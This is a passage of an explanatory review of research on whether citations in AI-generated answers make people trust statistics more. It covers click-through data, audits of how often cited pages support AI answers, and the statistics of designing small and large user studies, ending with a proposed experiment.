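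In the same study, participants could read the speeches behind the results on earlier charts. When the researchers removed this option for the last two charts, average perceived accuracy fell from 3.9 to 3.76 and then to 3.17. But these two charts showed sentiment instead of polarisation, and some participants disagreed with how ChatGPT had classified particular speeches. The two charts differed by 0.59 points, much more than the drop of 0.14 when the speeches were first removed, so the content of the charts seems to have mattered more than the missing speeches.

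### Official statistics in AI answers

*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes DataGemma, a set of Google models that draw on Data Commons to answer questions. Data Commons is a large collection of public statistics from organisations such as the United Nations and national census offices.

DataGemma can use statistics from Data Commons in two ways. In the first, the model writes an answer and adds a question for Data Commons beside each statistic. The system then looks up the official figure and shows it with a footnote naming the dataset and year. In the second, the system first retrieves tables from Data Commons, and a language model then uses them to write the answer.

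The researchers tested both methods on 101 questions. With the first method, the smaller model's own figures were right only 5% of the time and the larger model's 17%, while the figures from Data Commons were right 58% and 59% of the time. Many of the errors occurred because Data Commons returned a related statistic that did not answer the question, so a figure could have a genuine footnote to official data and still be wrong for the reader's purpose.

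With the second method, about 99% of the figures matched the retrieved tables, but only 24% to 29% of the answers used those tables. The models made more mistakes when they drew conclusions from the figures, such as which countries ranked in the top five. Of these conclusions, 72% to 76% were accurate. The models are from 2024, so the error rates are a poor guide to current tools.

The researchers also asked people unfamiliar with the project to compare DataGemma's answers with those of ordinary models. People preferred the footnoted answers in 62% of comparisons for the smaller model and 76% for the larger one. When the second method used official tables, people preferred its answers in 22 of 24 comparisons for one version and all 29 for the other.

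The footnoted answers also tended to contain more statistics, which the researchers think people liked, so these preferences don't show that people trusted the numbers because of the footnotes. It would be better to test the same answer with and without its footnotes.

### What the studies changed

| Study | What people judged | What the researchers changed | Test of a source citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
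| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Estimated apartment prices | Whether people saw the formula, and its complexity | No |
| Ahn and colleagues | Predicted chance of a second date | Explanations and feedback | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Answers to reasoning questions | The AI's accuracy and feedback | No |
| van der Bles and colleagues | Published statistics | Stated uncertainty | No |
| Burns and colleagues | Charts | Data source and reading instructions | Partly |
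| Correll and colleagues | Exam predictions | Amount of supporting information | No |
| Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues | Algorithms in described situations | A sentence about the method | No |
| Paraschou and colleagues | Charts of political speeches | A message about human validation | No |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | AI answers with statistics | Footnotes, official data and the text itself | Partly |

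The experiments on predictions are weak evidence of how citations affect trust in published statistics, because no source could have shown participants whether a couple wanted a second date. A reader who sees last month's unemployment rate with a link to the statistics office can check in a minute whether the AI copied it correctly, but a link for a forecast of next year's rate can show only who made the forecast and how. Citations should therefore be more helpful for judging published statistics than forecasts, provided that readers open the link and the figure is there.

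## Whether people open the links, and whether the links hold up

Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that included sources. People do so far less often in their own Google searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to install tracking software, during March 2025. They ran 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced a page with an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages.

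The 1% is approximate. Pew ran the searches again in April to see what each summary cited, and some summaries may have changed by then. Pew also collected only the first three links from each summary. Both limits would make Pew miss some clicks. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the summary's source.

People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when they saw a summary: in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same month of data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the wording and length of the search and for differences in how often people click. The odds of a click on a result were still roughly half as high when there was a summary.

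Google decides which searches get a summary, so this comparison can't show that summaries cause the drop. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomized field experiment in which these summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Someone who skips those results is also less likely to come across a different figure.

### What people say about checking

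People say they click on source links much more often than logs show. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. Among those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

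The Reuters Institute describes these answers as broadly in line with browsing data, but they are hard to reconcile with Pew's 1%. Even if the 33% made every click that Pew counted and saw as many summaries as everyone else, they would have clicked in only about 3% of visits, which few people would call "often". If "often" means at least one visit in four, this group alone would produce clicks in at least 8% of visits, eight times Pew's figure. The two studies cover different countries and months, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

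The survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues is easier to reconcile with the logs. In it, 39 people said they never verified answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 94.7% said they did some of the time. In Pew's data, people who saw any summaries made about 24 searches that produced one during the month. If they clicked a cited source in 1% of those searches, they would click one about every four months, and could still truthfully say that they sometimes check.

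People can also check an answer without opening its links. The most common method in Warren and colleagues' survey was to look for more information online, which Pew would have recorded as another search or a visit to a different site. The 1% therefore measures only how often people open cited sources, and they probably check a larger share of answers in some way.

Respondents were lukewarm about checking in general. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 3.41 to "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.12 to "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false". Checking only what seems obviously false offers little protection against wrong figures, because they rarely look that way. For example, a starting dose of 500 mg looks as plausible as 100 mg to someone who doesn't know the drug.

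Interviewees gave reasons for not relying on links. One had followed "sources and links that led to fake websites". Another saw no need to check an answer if the chatbot was very confident, reasoning that it must already have checked. Interviewees tended to prefer excerpts from the source to a bare link, because excerpts take less work to check.

A newer survey, reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), asked about chatbots instead of search. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. That figure includes the 91% who don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the share was 42%, as Press Gazette reported, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. These figures are still self-reported, and Pew's data give good reason to think they are too high.

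### Do people click because they trust an answer or because they doubt it?

In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The other published figures imply that the share was also about 20% among people who neither trusted nor distrusted the answers. Half the group trusted the answers and the overall share was 33%, so the other half must have averaged about 20%. Reported clicking was therefore about equally common among neutral and distrustful people, and higher only among those who trusted the answers.

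The Reuters Institute offers two explanations. People may use links to learn more about an answer they already believe, or they may come to trust AI answers because the sources they open confirm those answers. Age could also explain some of the 26-point gap, since younger people reported clicking more and having slightly more trust. It can't explain much, because the youngest and oldest groups differed by only about 12 points in clicking.

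The experiments found the opposite. Ding and colleagues' participants checked citations more when they trusted an answer less. The results may conflict because the survey compared people, while the experiment also compared answers. The invented example below, in which each person sees 100 answers, shows how both patterns can occur together.

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Links opened for trusted answers | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
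| Links opened for doubted answers | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Links opened in total | 36 of 100 | 17 of 100 |

Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic both open links more often when they doubt an answer, but the enthusiast, who trusts most answers, still opens twice as many links as the sceptic. Surveying them with one question about trust and one about clicking would link higher trust with more clicking.

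This can't be the whole explanation, because the fact-checking experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues also compared different people and found that those who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more. But participants in an experiment have to deal with the AI's answer. At home, many of the people with the strongest doubts may scroll past it and never get as far as deciding whether to click a link. The 2026 survey fits this idea, since 44% of people who used AI chatbots trusted the news they gave, compared with 17% of people who didn't use them.

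People's stated reasons for clicking suggest that some want more detail and some want to check what they've read. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 51% of chatbot users who clicked through said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of people who clicked through from search engines and 60% from social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the other two groups to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source.

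None of these correlations shows what opening a link does to trust. A person who opens a link out of curiosity and one who opens it out of suspicion look the same in a browsing log. To tell them apart, researchers would need to record how much each person trusted the answer just before and after the click.

### How often the cited pages support the answer

A reader who doesn't open a link relies on the AI tool to cite a page that supports its answer. Several audits have measured how often the cited pages support the answers.

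The largest audit of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source.

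Google's Gemini accounts for much of that rate. The version tested, 2.5 Flash, had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and 15% each for Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search tool Perplexity. The other three average 18%. The questions may have made Gemini look worse than it would in ordinary use, because each one asked the tool to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it.

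These answers are now about a year and a half old, and sourcing had already been improving. The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of Copilot's answers with significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% between the two tests. ChatGPT and Perplexity also improved, but Gemini's share stayed at about 47%.

Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews reached very different results. Xu and colleagues collected answers to trending searches in March and April and split them into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of these claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% and did not address the other 7.0%, at least in the text that the researchers' software could retrieve.

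For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. One answer included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

| Audit | Tools and dates | What the researchers counted | Rate |
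|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, May–June 2025 | Answers with significant sourcing problems | 31% |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Single claims that the cited pages did not support | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | Cited statements that the cited pages did not support | About 43% |

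The gap between 11% and 43% may reflect differences in the questions and methods rather than a decline in AI Overviews over the summer. Health questions may be harder to source than trending searches, and the ones in this audit were long, averaging 44 words. The researchers also divided the answers differently. Agnoli and colleagues counted about one statement per 40 words, so many of their statements probably contained several claims. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, a statement with five claims would be fully supported only 56% of the time (0.89⁵).

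Both audits used software to judge whether sources supported the statements. Agnoli and colleagues compared their software's judgements with human judgements on 100 statements and found 19 disagreements. In 16 of these, the people thought the source supported the statement, but the software rated it unsupported. The rate of support was 47.1% before correcting for such errors and 56.7% after.

Results also vary among "deep research" tools, which search many pages and write a long report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to ranged from 78% for OpenAI's tool to 94% for Claude with search. In a later test with different scoring, the best system got only 65% for citation quality.

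*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined whether the links in such reports worked, whether the pages were on the right topic, and whether they agreed with the claims. As the tools searched more, factual accuracy fell, but the links worked and led to relevant pages about as often as before. A reader who only glances at the links would not notice the decline.

### Figures in the audits

The journalists in the EBU and BBC study rated numbers together with names, dates and other facts, so there is no overall error rate for numbers. But two of their questions had a single number as the answer. When they asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. The share was 9%, the lowest for any question, when they asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

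Whether a number keeps changing seems to matter more than whether the answer is a number at all. Death tolls differed between articles from different days, so a tool could easily cite a genuine report that was out of date, while the number of host countries was the same in every article.

When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, the chatbot answered with detailed statistics, many of which did not appear in either of the sources it cited. The journalist found it nearly impossible to tell whether the numbers were right. An ordinary reader who opened both links would have had the same difficulty, and the answer would have looked well sourced to anyone who didn't open them.

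### What an unopened link is worth

A link can justify some extra trust even if nobody opens it, provided that figures with links are right more often than figures without them. The chance that a figure with a link is right depends on three things:

chance of being right = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of links that support their figures, a is the chance that a figure is right when its link supports it, and b is the chance that it is right when its link doesn't. Suppose a is 95%, b is 60%, and figures without links are right 70% of the time. These three percentages are invented, but the first two values of s in the table come from the 2026 audits.

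| Share of links that support their figures | Chance that a figure with a link is right | Justified change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 91% | +21 points |
| 57% | 80% | +10 points |
| 20% | 67% | −3 points |

Readers should trust figures considerably more when the links are good, and less than figures without links when the links are very bad. The experiments measured trust ratings, not probabilities, so their gains can't be compared directly with these changes. Still, those gains were small, so readers of a well-sourced tool may be giving its links too little weight.

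The calculation also assumes that supported figures are right much more often than unsupported ones. If both were right equally often (a = b), the share of sound links would make no difference. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well citations supported an answer and how accurate the answer was by doctors' standards. But those standards covered what a good answer to the whole question should contain, not whether each statement was true. For a figure copied from a statistics office, support from the cited page should be much stronger evidence that the figure is right.

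Readers who don't open links have few other ways to judge whether a figure is supported. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims, so a respected source is not a reliable sign of support. Readers also don't seem to notice an occasional bad link, since a single invalid reference made no significant difference to trust in Li and Aral's experiment. If unopened links raise trust, they are therefore likely to raise it for right and wrong figures alike, which leaves people no better at telling them apart.

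People would find few of the bad links by clicking. Suppose they see 1,000 AI answers, each with one cited figure, and 11% of the citations don't support their figures. If people open 1% of the links, and are as likely to open a bad link as a good one, they will open about one of the 110 bad ones.

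## What a small user study can and cannot establish

A student or product team testing whether sources make people trust AI-produced figures may be able to recruit only about 40 people. A study that size can detect a very large effect, but citations raised trust only slightly in earlier experiments. If the true gain is similar and each person rates one answer, more than nine in ten such studies will find no statistically significant difference.

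### Ten statements and 30 people per group

The closest small study is by Law and colleagues, who ran two experiments with 90 people each. All participants did some data analysis at work. They rated ten statements about online shopping data from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate), then rated the chatbot's reliability and their own understanding of how it worked.

In each experiment, 30 people saw only the statements, 30 also saw program code and its output, and 30 saw the statements with what the researchers call citations. The citations were panels, already open beside each statement, that showed the steps and results behind each figure. All the statements in the first experiment were correct. In the second, described earlier, four statements contained errors, such as rounding 1,844 up to "over 2,000", and the panels highlighted them in red.

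| Average rating, from −3 to 3 | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of right statements, experiment 1 | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Accuracy of right statements, experiment 2 | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy of wrong statements, experiment 2 | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Chatbot's reliability, experiment 1 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| Chatbot's reliability, experiment 2 | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
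| Own understanding, experiment 1 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
| Own understanding, experiment 2 | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |

In the first experiment, citations raised perceived accuracy by 1.62 points, a d of about 1.8. Thirty people per group is plenty to detect an effect that large. The d is high partly because the researchers averaged each person's ten ratings, which reduces the spread.

The study was much less able to detect medium-sized effects. Law and colleagues calculated that 30 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting one, but the standard calculation gives about 53. With 30, the chance is only slightly above 50%.

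In the second experiment, people who saw citations rated the chatbot 0.6 points less reliable than people who saw no explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The researchers suggest that the benefit of explanations and the harm from visible errors may have cancelled out. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 0.1, and the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a drop of 0.6, so citations may well have made the chatbot seem less reliable.

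In *The Most Trustworthy AI Output Is the Least Reliable*, published on a personal website, Lucic describes a more informal test in which one expert rated AI-written briefings without knowing which ones used real data. Lucic argues that fabricated text can look more trustworthy because a model can invent any number of citations and specific figures. This explanation is worth testing, but one expert's ratings can't show how most readers would react.

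### Six people and 240 answers

Sohn, Hong and Park describe an even smaller study in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 workshop paper. Six people answered trivia questions with help from ChatGPT, which was wrong half the time. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and some came with an unrelated source. Participants could click to view the source before accepting or rejecting the answer.

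| Answers adopted | With "I'm not sure" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source supported the answer | 34 of 60 (56.7%) | 38 of 60 (63.3%) |
| Source was unrelated | 30 of 60 (50.0%) | 36 of 60 (60.0%) |

The researchers conclude that the uncertain wording reduced adoption more when the source was unrelated. Adoption fell by six answers in that case and by four when the source supported the answer, so the conclusion depends on a difference of two answers. Even if all 240 decisions were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 25 percentage points.

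The evidence that uncertain wording made people check more is stronger. Participants viewed the source for 70% of answers with uncertain wording and 30% of answers without it. The paper has no significance tests or individual results. If all six people checked more often with the wording, the p-value would be about 0.03 (2 × 0.5⁶), which is the probability that all six would lean the same way by chance.

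Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Of the 120 answers with unrelated sources, participants viewed the sources for 64 and adopted about ten of those answers. They adopted 66 of the 120, so they must have adopted nearly all of the 56 whose sources they didn't view. By the same calculation, they adopted only about 62% of the answers whose sources were supporting but not viewed. The paper doesn't explain why these rates differ, even though people who haven't viewed a source shouldn't know whether it supports the answer.

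Sohn and colleagues also do not report right and wrong answers separately. If about half of the 64 answers were right, participants must have rejected at least two-thirds of the right ones after viewing an unrelated source. An irrelevant link can therefore lead people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. The pilot can't show whether sources raise trust, because every answer came with a source.

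### Twenty people per group

In a hypothetical study, an AI tool tells 40 people that 12.4% of adults in the fictional county of Tarnshire have diabetes. Twenty of them also see a plain link to county health data. Each group's trust ratings average 4.8 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

The observed difference is zero, but the true difference could be far from it. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is:

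√(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.316

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.62, or 0.64 with the slightly larger multiplier used for small samples. On the seven-point scale, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.77 points. A change of a full point is therefore unlikely, but a gain eight times as large as Li and Aral's would still fit the data.

To calculate how many people a study needs, researchers first choose the effect they want to detect. For 80% power at the usual significance threshold, the formula is:

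people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. The table uses two effect sizes from earlier experiments. One is 0.19, for five citations compared with none in Ding and colleagues' data, and the other is 0.08, for references in Li and Aral's experiment.

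| People per group | Margin of error, in standard deviations | Power if d is 0.19 | Power if d is 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.64 | 9% | 6% |
| 100 | ±0.28 | 27% | 9% |
| 435 | ±0.13 | 80% | 22% |
| 2,450 | ±0.06 | Over 99% | 80% |

With 20 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is large (a Cohen's d of about 0.9 or more). A study with 6% power is barely more likely to produce a significant result than it would be if there were no true effect, when the chance is 5%.

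A significant result from such a small study would also be misleading. With 20 participants per group, an observed difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.19 standard deviations, every significant estimate would be more than three times the true size, and the average one about four times. About 6% of significant results would also point in the wrong direction, rising to about a quarter if the true effect is 0.08.

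This makes a pilot a poor guide to how many people the main study needs. Suppose the true effect is 0.19 and the pilot gives an estimate of 0.78, the average among significant results for an effect of that size. Using 0.78 in the sample-size formula gives about 26 people per group. A study of that size would have only about 10% power to detect the true effect.

Small studies can still be useful when combined. Twenty-two studies with 20 people per group have 440 per group in total, enough to detect an effect of 0.19 if they use similar methods. But the combined estimate will be too high if researchers publish only significant results.

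### Showing that an effect is negligible

To argue that sources make no meaningful difference to trust, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Then they run two tests, one against an increase in trust of at least 0.2 and one against a decrease of at least 0.2. If both are significant, the data rule out effects that large. In practice, researchers can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

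With 20 people per group, the 90% interval is about ±0.53 even when the observed difference is zero, so the study can't pass the test whatever its result. If the true effect is zero, about 430 people per group give an 80% chance of passing. If the true effect is 0.08, a study of that size has only about a 54% chance, because its estimate will more often fall close to the limit.

The choice of limit matters as much as the sample size. Both 0.19 and 0.08 are below 0.2, so a study could pass this test without contradicting the experiments that found small gains. Ruling out effects beyond 0.08 would take about 2,700 people per group.

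A Bayes factor, another way to assess a null result, compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In the invented study, the observed difference of zero is only about 1.2 times as probable if sources have no effect as if the effect is 0.19. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would become about 55% confident that sources have no effect. With 435 people per group, the same observed difference would be about 50 times as probable under no effect as under an effect of 0.19.

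The strength of the evidence for no effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. A common default in statistical software treats large effects as quite likely, with a 50% chance that the effect is beyond 0.71 in either direction. Compared with that alternative, the 40-person study favours no effect by about 3.2 to 1. This higher ratio mainly shows that a large effect is unlikely. The earlier experiments gave little reason to expect a large effect, so the ratio is less convincing than it sounds.

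### Showing each person both versions

A small study can be much more precise if each person rates some answers with sources and some without, because differences in how generously people rate then largely cancel out. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.4 between ratings by the same person, which is close to the rough estimate from Li and Aral's experiment.

| How the 40 people take part | Margin of error, in standard deviations | Power if d is 0.19 | Power if d is 0.08 |
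|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one answer per person | ±0.64 | 9% | 6% |
| Two groups, ten answers per person | ±0.43 | 14% | 7% |
| One group, five answers with sources and five without | ±0.16 | 67% | 17% |

The last row assumes that showing sources affects everyone equally. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the power to detect an average effect of 0.19 falls from 67% to about 53%.

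One risk of this design is that the order of the comparisons may matter. In the study by Łajewska and Balog, people always compared two answers without explanations before comparing the same answers with them. Nobody compared a pair twice without explanations, so some people may have changed their minds only because they looked again. The website also let participants go back and change their first rating, although the researchers told them not to.

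Xu and colleagues varied which version of their AI tool participants used first. This balances out the effects of practice and tiredness, but using one version can still affect how people judge the other. Someone who has just seen five figures with links may wonder what is wrong with a sixth that has none. The measured difference in trust would then be larger than it would be for ordinary users, since most tools show sources consistently or not at all.

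Participants may also guess the purpose of the study, which is easy when only some answers have links. They may then give the ratings they think the researchers want. Asking them at the end what they thought the study was about can show how many guessed, but it can't undo the effect on their ratings.

### Why calibration is harder to test

As the earlier example with ten figures showed, calibration can improve without any change in average trust. To test it, researchers need wrong figures as well as right ones, each with and without sources. They then compare two gaps:

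change in calibration = (right − wrong, with sources) − (right − wrong, without sources)

When the effect of sources on trust depends on another factor, statisticians call this an interaction, and estimating it takes more people. Suppose N people each rate one answer, and the ratings have a variance of 1. To measure the effect of sources, researchers compare two averages from N/2 people each, so the variance of the difference is 2/N + 2/N = 4/N. To measure the interaction, they compare four averages from N/4 people each, so the variance is 4 × 4/N = 16/N. The standard error is therefore twice as large, and detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people.

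Detecting an interaction of 0.19 would take about 3,480 people, compared with 870 for an overall effect of the same size. An interaction half as large would take nearly 14,000. But if sources raised trust in right figures by 0.19 and lowered trust in wrong ones by the same amount, the interaction would be 0.38, and 870 people would be enough. Average trust across right and wrong figures would then stay the same, and a study that showed only right figures would miss the drop in trust in wrong ones.

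Kim and colleagues detected such an interaction with 308 people, each of whom judged right and wrong answers both with and without sources.

Researchers also have to make sure that each participant sees every kind of answer. In *Trust in Information in the Age of Generative AI*, Drohomirecki (2026) calculated that an experiment with true and false statements by people and AI needed 486 participants, and created 500 AI personas to take part. Each persona judged five statements drawn at random from 80. Only 124 personas saw all four kinds of statement, and the analysis left out the rest. The ratings are also weak evidence about human trust because they came from AI personas.

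That loss was predictable, because five random draws from four equally common kinds include all four only about 25% of the time. Giving each participant one statement of each kind, plus a fifth at random, would have made all 500 usable.

### High ratings, missed links and too few figures

If people already give a figure the highest rating, showing its source can't raise that rating, however many participants the study has. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, correct statements with citations averaged 2.79 out of a maximum of 3, which left almost no room for improvement. If a source link would add 0.2 points to everyone's rating but half the participants already give the top mark, the average can rise by only 0.1. Unfamiliar figures and a scale from 0 to 100 leave more room for ratings to rise.

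Participants may also miss the links. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested labels showing whether a person or an AI had written a comment. Participants answered a check question about the label correctly 82.2% of the time, but only 67.3% of the time for comments labelled as written by AI with human help. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested labels and credits on news photos with 2,870 British adults, who were poor at recalling where the photos came from.

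If a link affects only the people who notice it, the sample size needed if everyone noticed must be divided by the square of the share who do. A study needs about 1.5 times as many people if 82% notice the link, and about 2.2 times as many if 67% do.

When some participants don't notice the link, it is safer to compare everyone by assigned group, and report separately how many noticed, than to analyse only those who did. People who notice the link may be more careful than others, and researchers can't tell who in the group without links would have noticed one. Researchers can also point out the links in advance, as He and Liu did with their video, which participants could not skip. That makes people more likely to notice the sources, but also more likely to guess what the study is about.

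When a study uses only a few figures, its results may also depend on which ones were chosen. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, people without explanations rated the wrong statements as more accurate than the right ones (1.63 compared with 1.11). They had no evidence to reveal the errors, so the wrong statements were probably more plausible. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a right and a wrong version of each statement.

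The effect of showing a source may also vary from one figure to another. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.15, a study that uses two figures has a standard error of about 0.11 from the choice of figures alone, however many people take part. With 20 figures, that error falls to about 0.03.

Small studies also often measure many things at once. Xu and colleagues compared 16 measures, and trust was significantly higher with coloured underlines (p = 0.036). If the measures were independent and the underlines had no effect, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result. Seven measures differed significantly, so the underlines probably affected something. But the result for trust alone would not be significant after a standard correction for 16 tests.

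### What small studies do well

A small study of ten people is enough to find most of the misunderstandings that are common among users, but not to estimate how common they are. If 20% of people misread a citation in the same way, the chance that at least one of ten participants does so is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 5% misread it, the chance is 40%.

One participant in Xu and colleagues' study said trust rose when the tool showed a confidence score of 100%. The score measured only how closely a quotation matched the source document. Another participant noticed that some documents were outdated, so a perfect match could still give an old figure. A product team would not need a significance test to learn from these comments that the score needs a clearer label.

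Small studies can also explain behaviour. In *PaperTrail*, participants appreciated the detailed evidence but found it cluttered the interface. For *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, Koghee (2026) interviewed law students before and after they experimented with how an AI tool finds documents. Koghee concludes that this experience may not raise trust overall but can help students decide when to verify an answer. Interviews are good for learning how people make that decision, but measuring calibration also requires recording which right and wrong answers they accept.

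Some of the most informative research began with small studies. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and noticed that explanations, contradictions and sources affected how much the participants relied on its answers. They then tested all three in the larger experiment. Warren and colleagues held interviews before their survey and experiment. The interviews showed that people understood the chatbot's confidence in different ways, which an average rating would not have revealed.

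A pilot can also catch mistakes in the test materials. When Drohomirecki asked ChatGPT for true statements, it included the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from orbit, which Drohomirecki replaced after a manual check. An error like this matters more in a study of calibration, because the study would count people who correctly reject the statement as wrong.

### A workable design

A study of about 1,200 people could test both trust and calibration. Researchers would first prepare 48 figures from published statistics, each in a right and a wrong version. The errors should be realistic, such as a figure from the wrong year or for a different population. The figures should be unfamiliar enough that people can't remember them.

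Chance would decide which of three groups each participant joins:

| Group of 400 people | What appears beside each figure |
|---|---|
| No source | Nothing |
| Useful source | A link to a page that gives the correct figure |
| Irrelevant source | A link that looks the same but leads to a page on the topic without the figure |

Each person would see 16 figures, eight right and eight wrong, in random order. Within each group, the right and wrong versions of every figure would appear equally often. Participants would be less likely to guess the study's purpose because each would see answers only with links or only without them.

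For each figure, participants would decide whether to use it in a short report and estimate the chance that it is correct, from 0 to 100%. They would earn a small bonus for using correct figures and leaving out incorrect ones. At the end, they would rate their trust in the tool, say whether they had noticed any links, and guess what the study was about. The website would record which links they opened and for how long.

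Before the main study, about ten people could try it while thinking aloud, and another 40 could complete it normally. The researchers would use this pilot to fix confusing questions, check that ratings are not too close to the top of the scale and estimate how similar each person's ratings are to one another. They would not use it to estimate the effect of showing sources.

If ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.4, a study with two groups of 400 people would have about 98% power to detect an effect of 0.19 on perceived accuracy. It would have only about 40% power to detect an effect of 0.08, and would need about 1,075 people per group to reach 80%. If the effect is actually zero, groups of 400 would almost certainly be enough to rule out effects beyond 0.2.

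This design also needs little of the extra data that testing calibration can require. Each person judges both right and wrong figures, so differences in how generously people rate cancel out of the gap between their ratings of the two. Even if some people are much better than others at spotting errors, the study would have 80% power to detect a change of about 0.11 in that gap. It could also detect a fall of about five percentage points in the acceptance of wrong figures, assuming that people accept about 70% of them and that each person's decisions are correlated at 0.2.

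Comparing the groups would help explain the result. If links to useful sources make people accept more right figures and fewer wrong ones, people are using the evidence. If links make people accept more figures, both right and wrong, whether or not the sources are useful, people are probably responding to the mere presence of a source. If acceptance doesn't change and few people notice or open the links, most people are probably ignoring them.

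The researchers should register the main outcome, the analysis and the limits for the equivalence test before collecting data. The analysis should allow for differences between people and between figures, rather than treat the 19,200 judgements as independent. At the roughly £13 an hour that Law and colleagues paid, 1,200 people taking 15 minutes each would cost about £3,900, before bonuses and platform fees.
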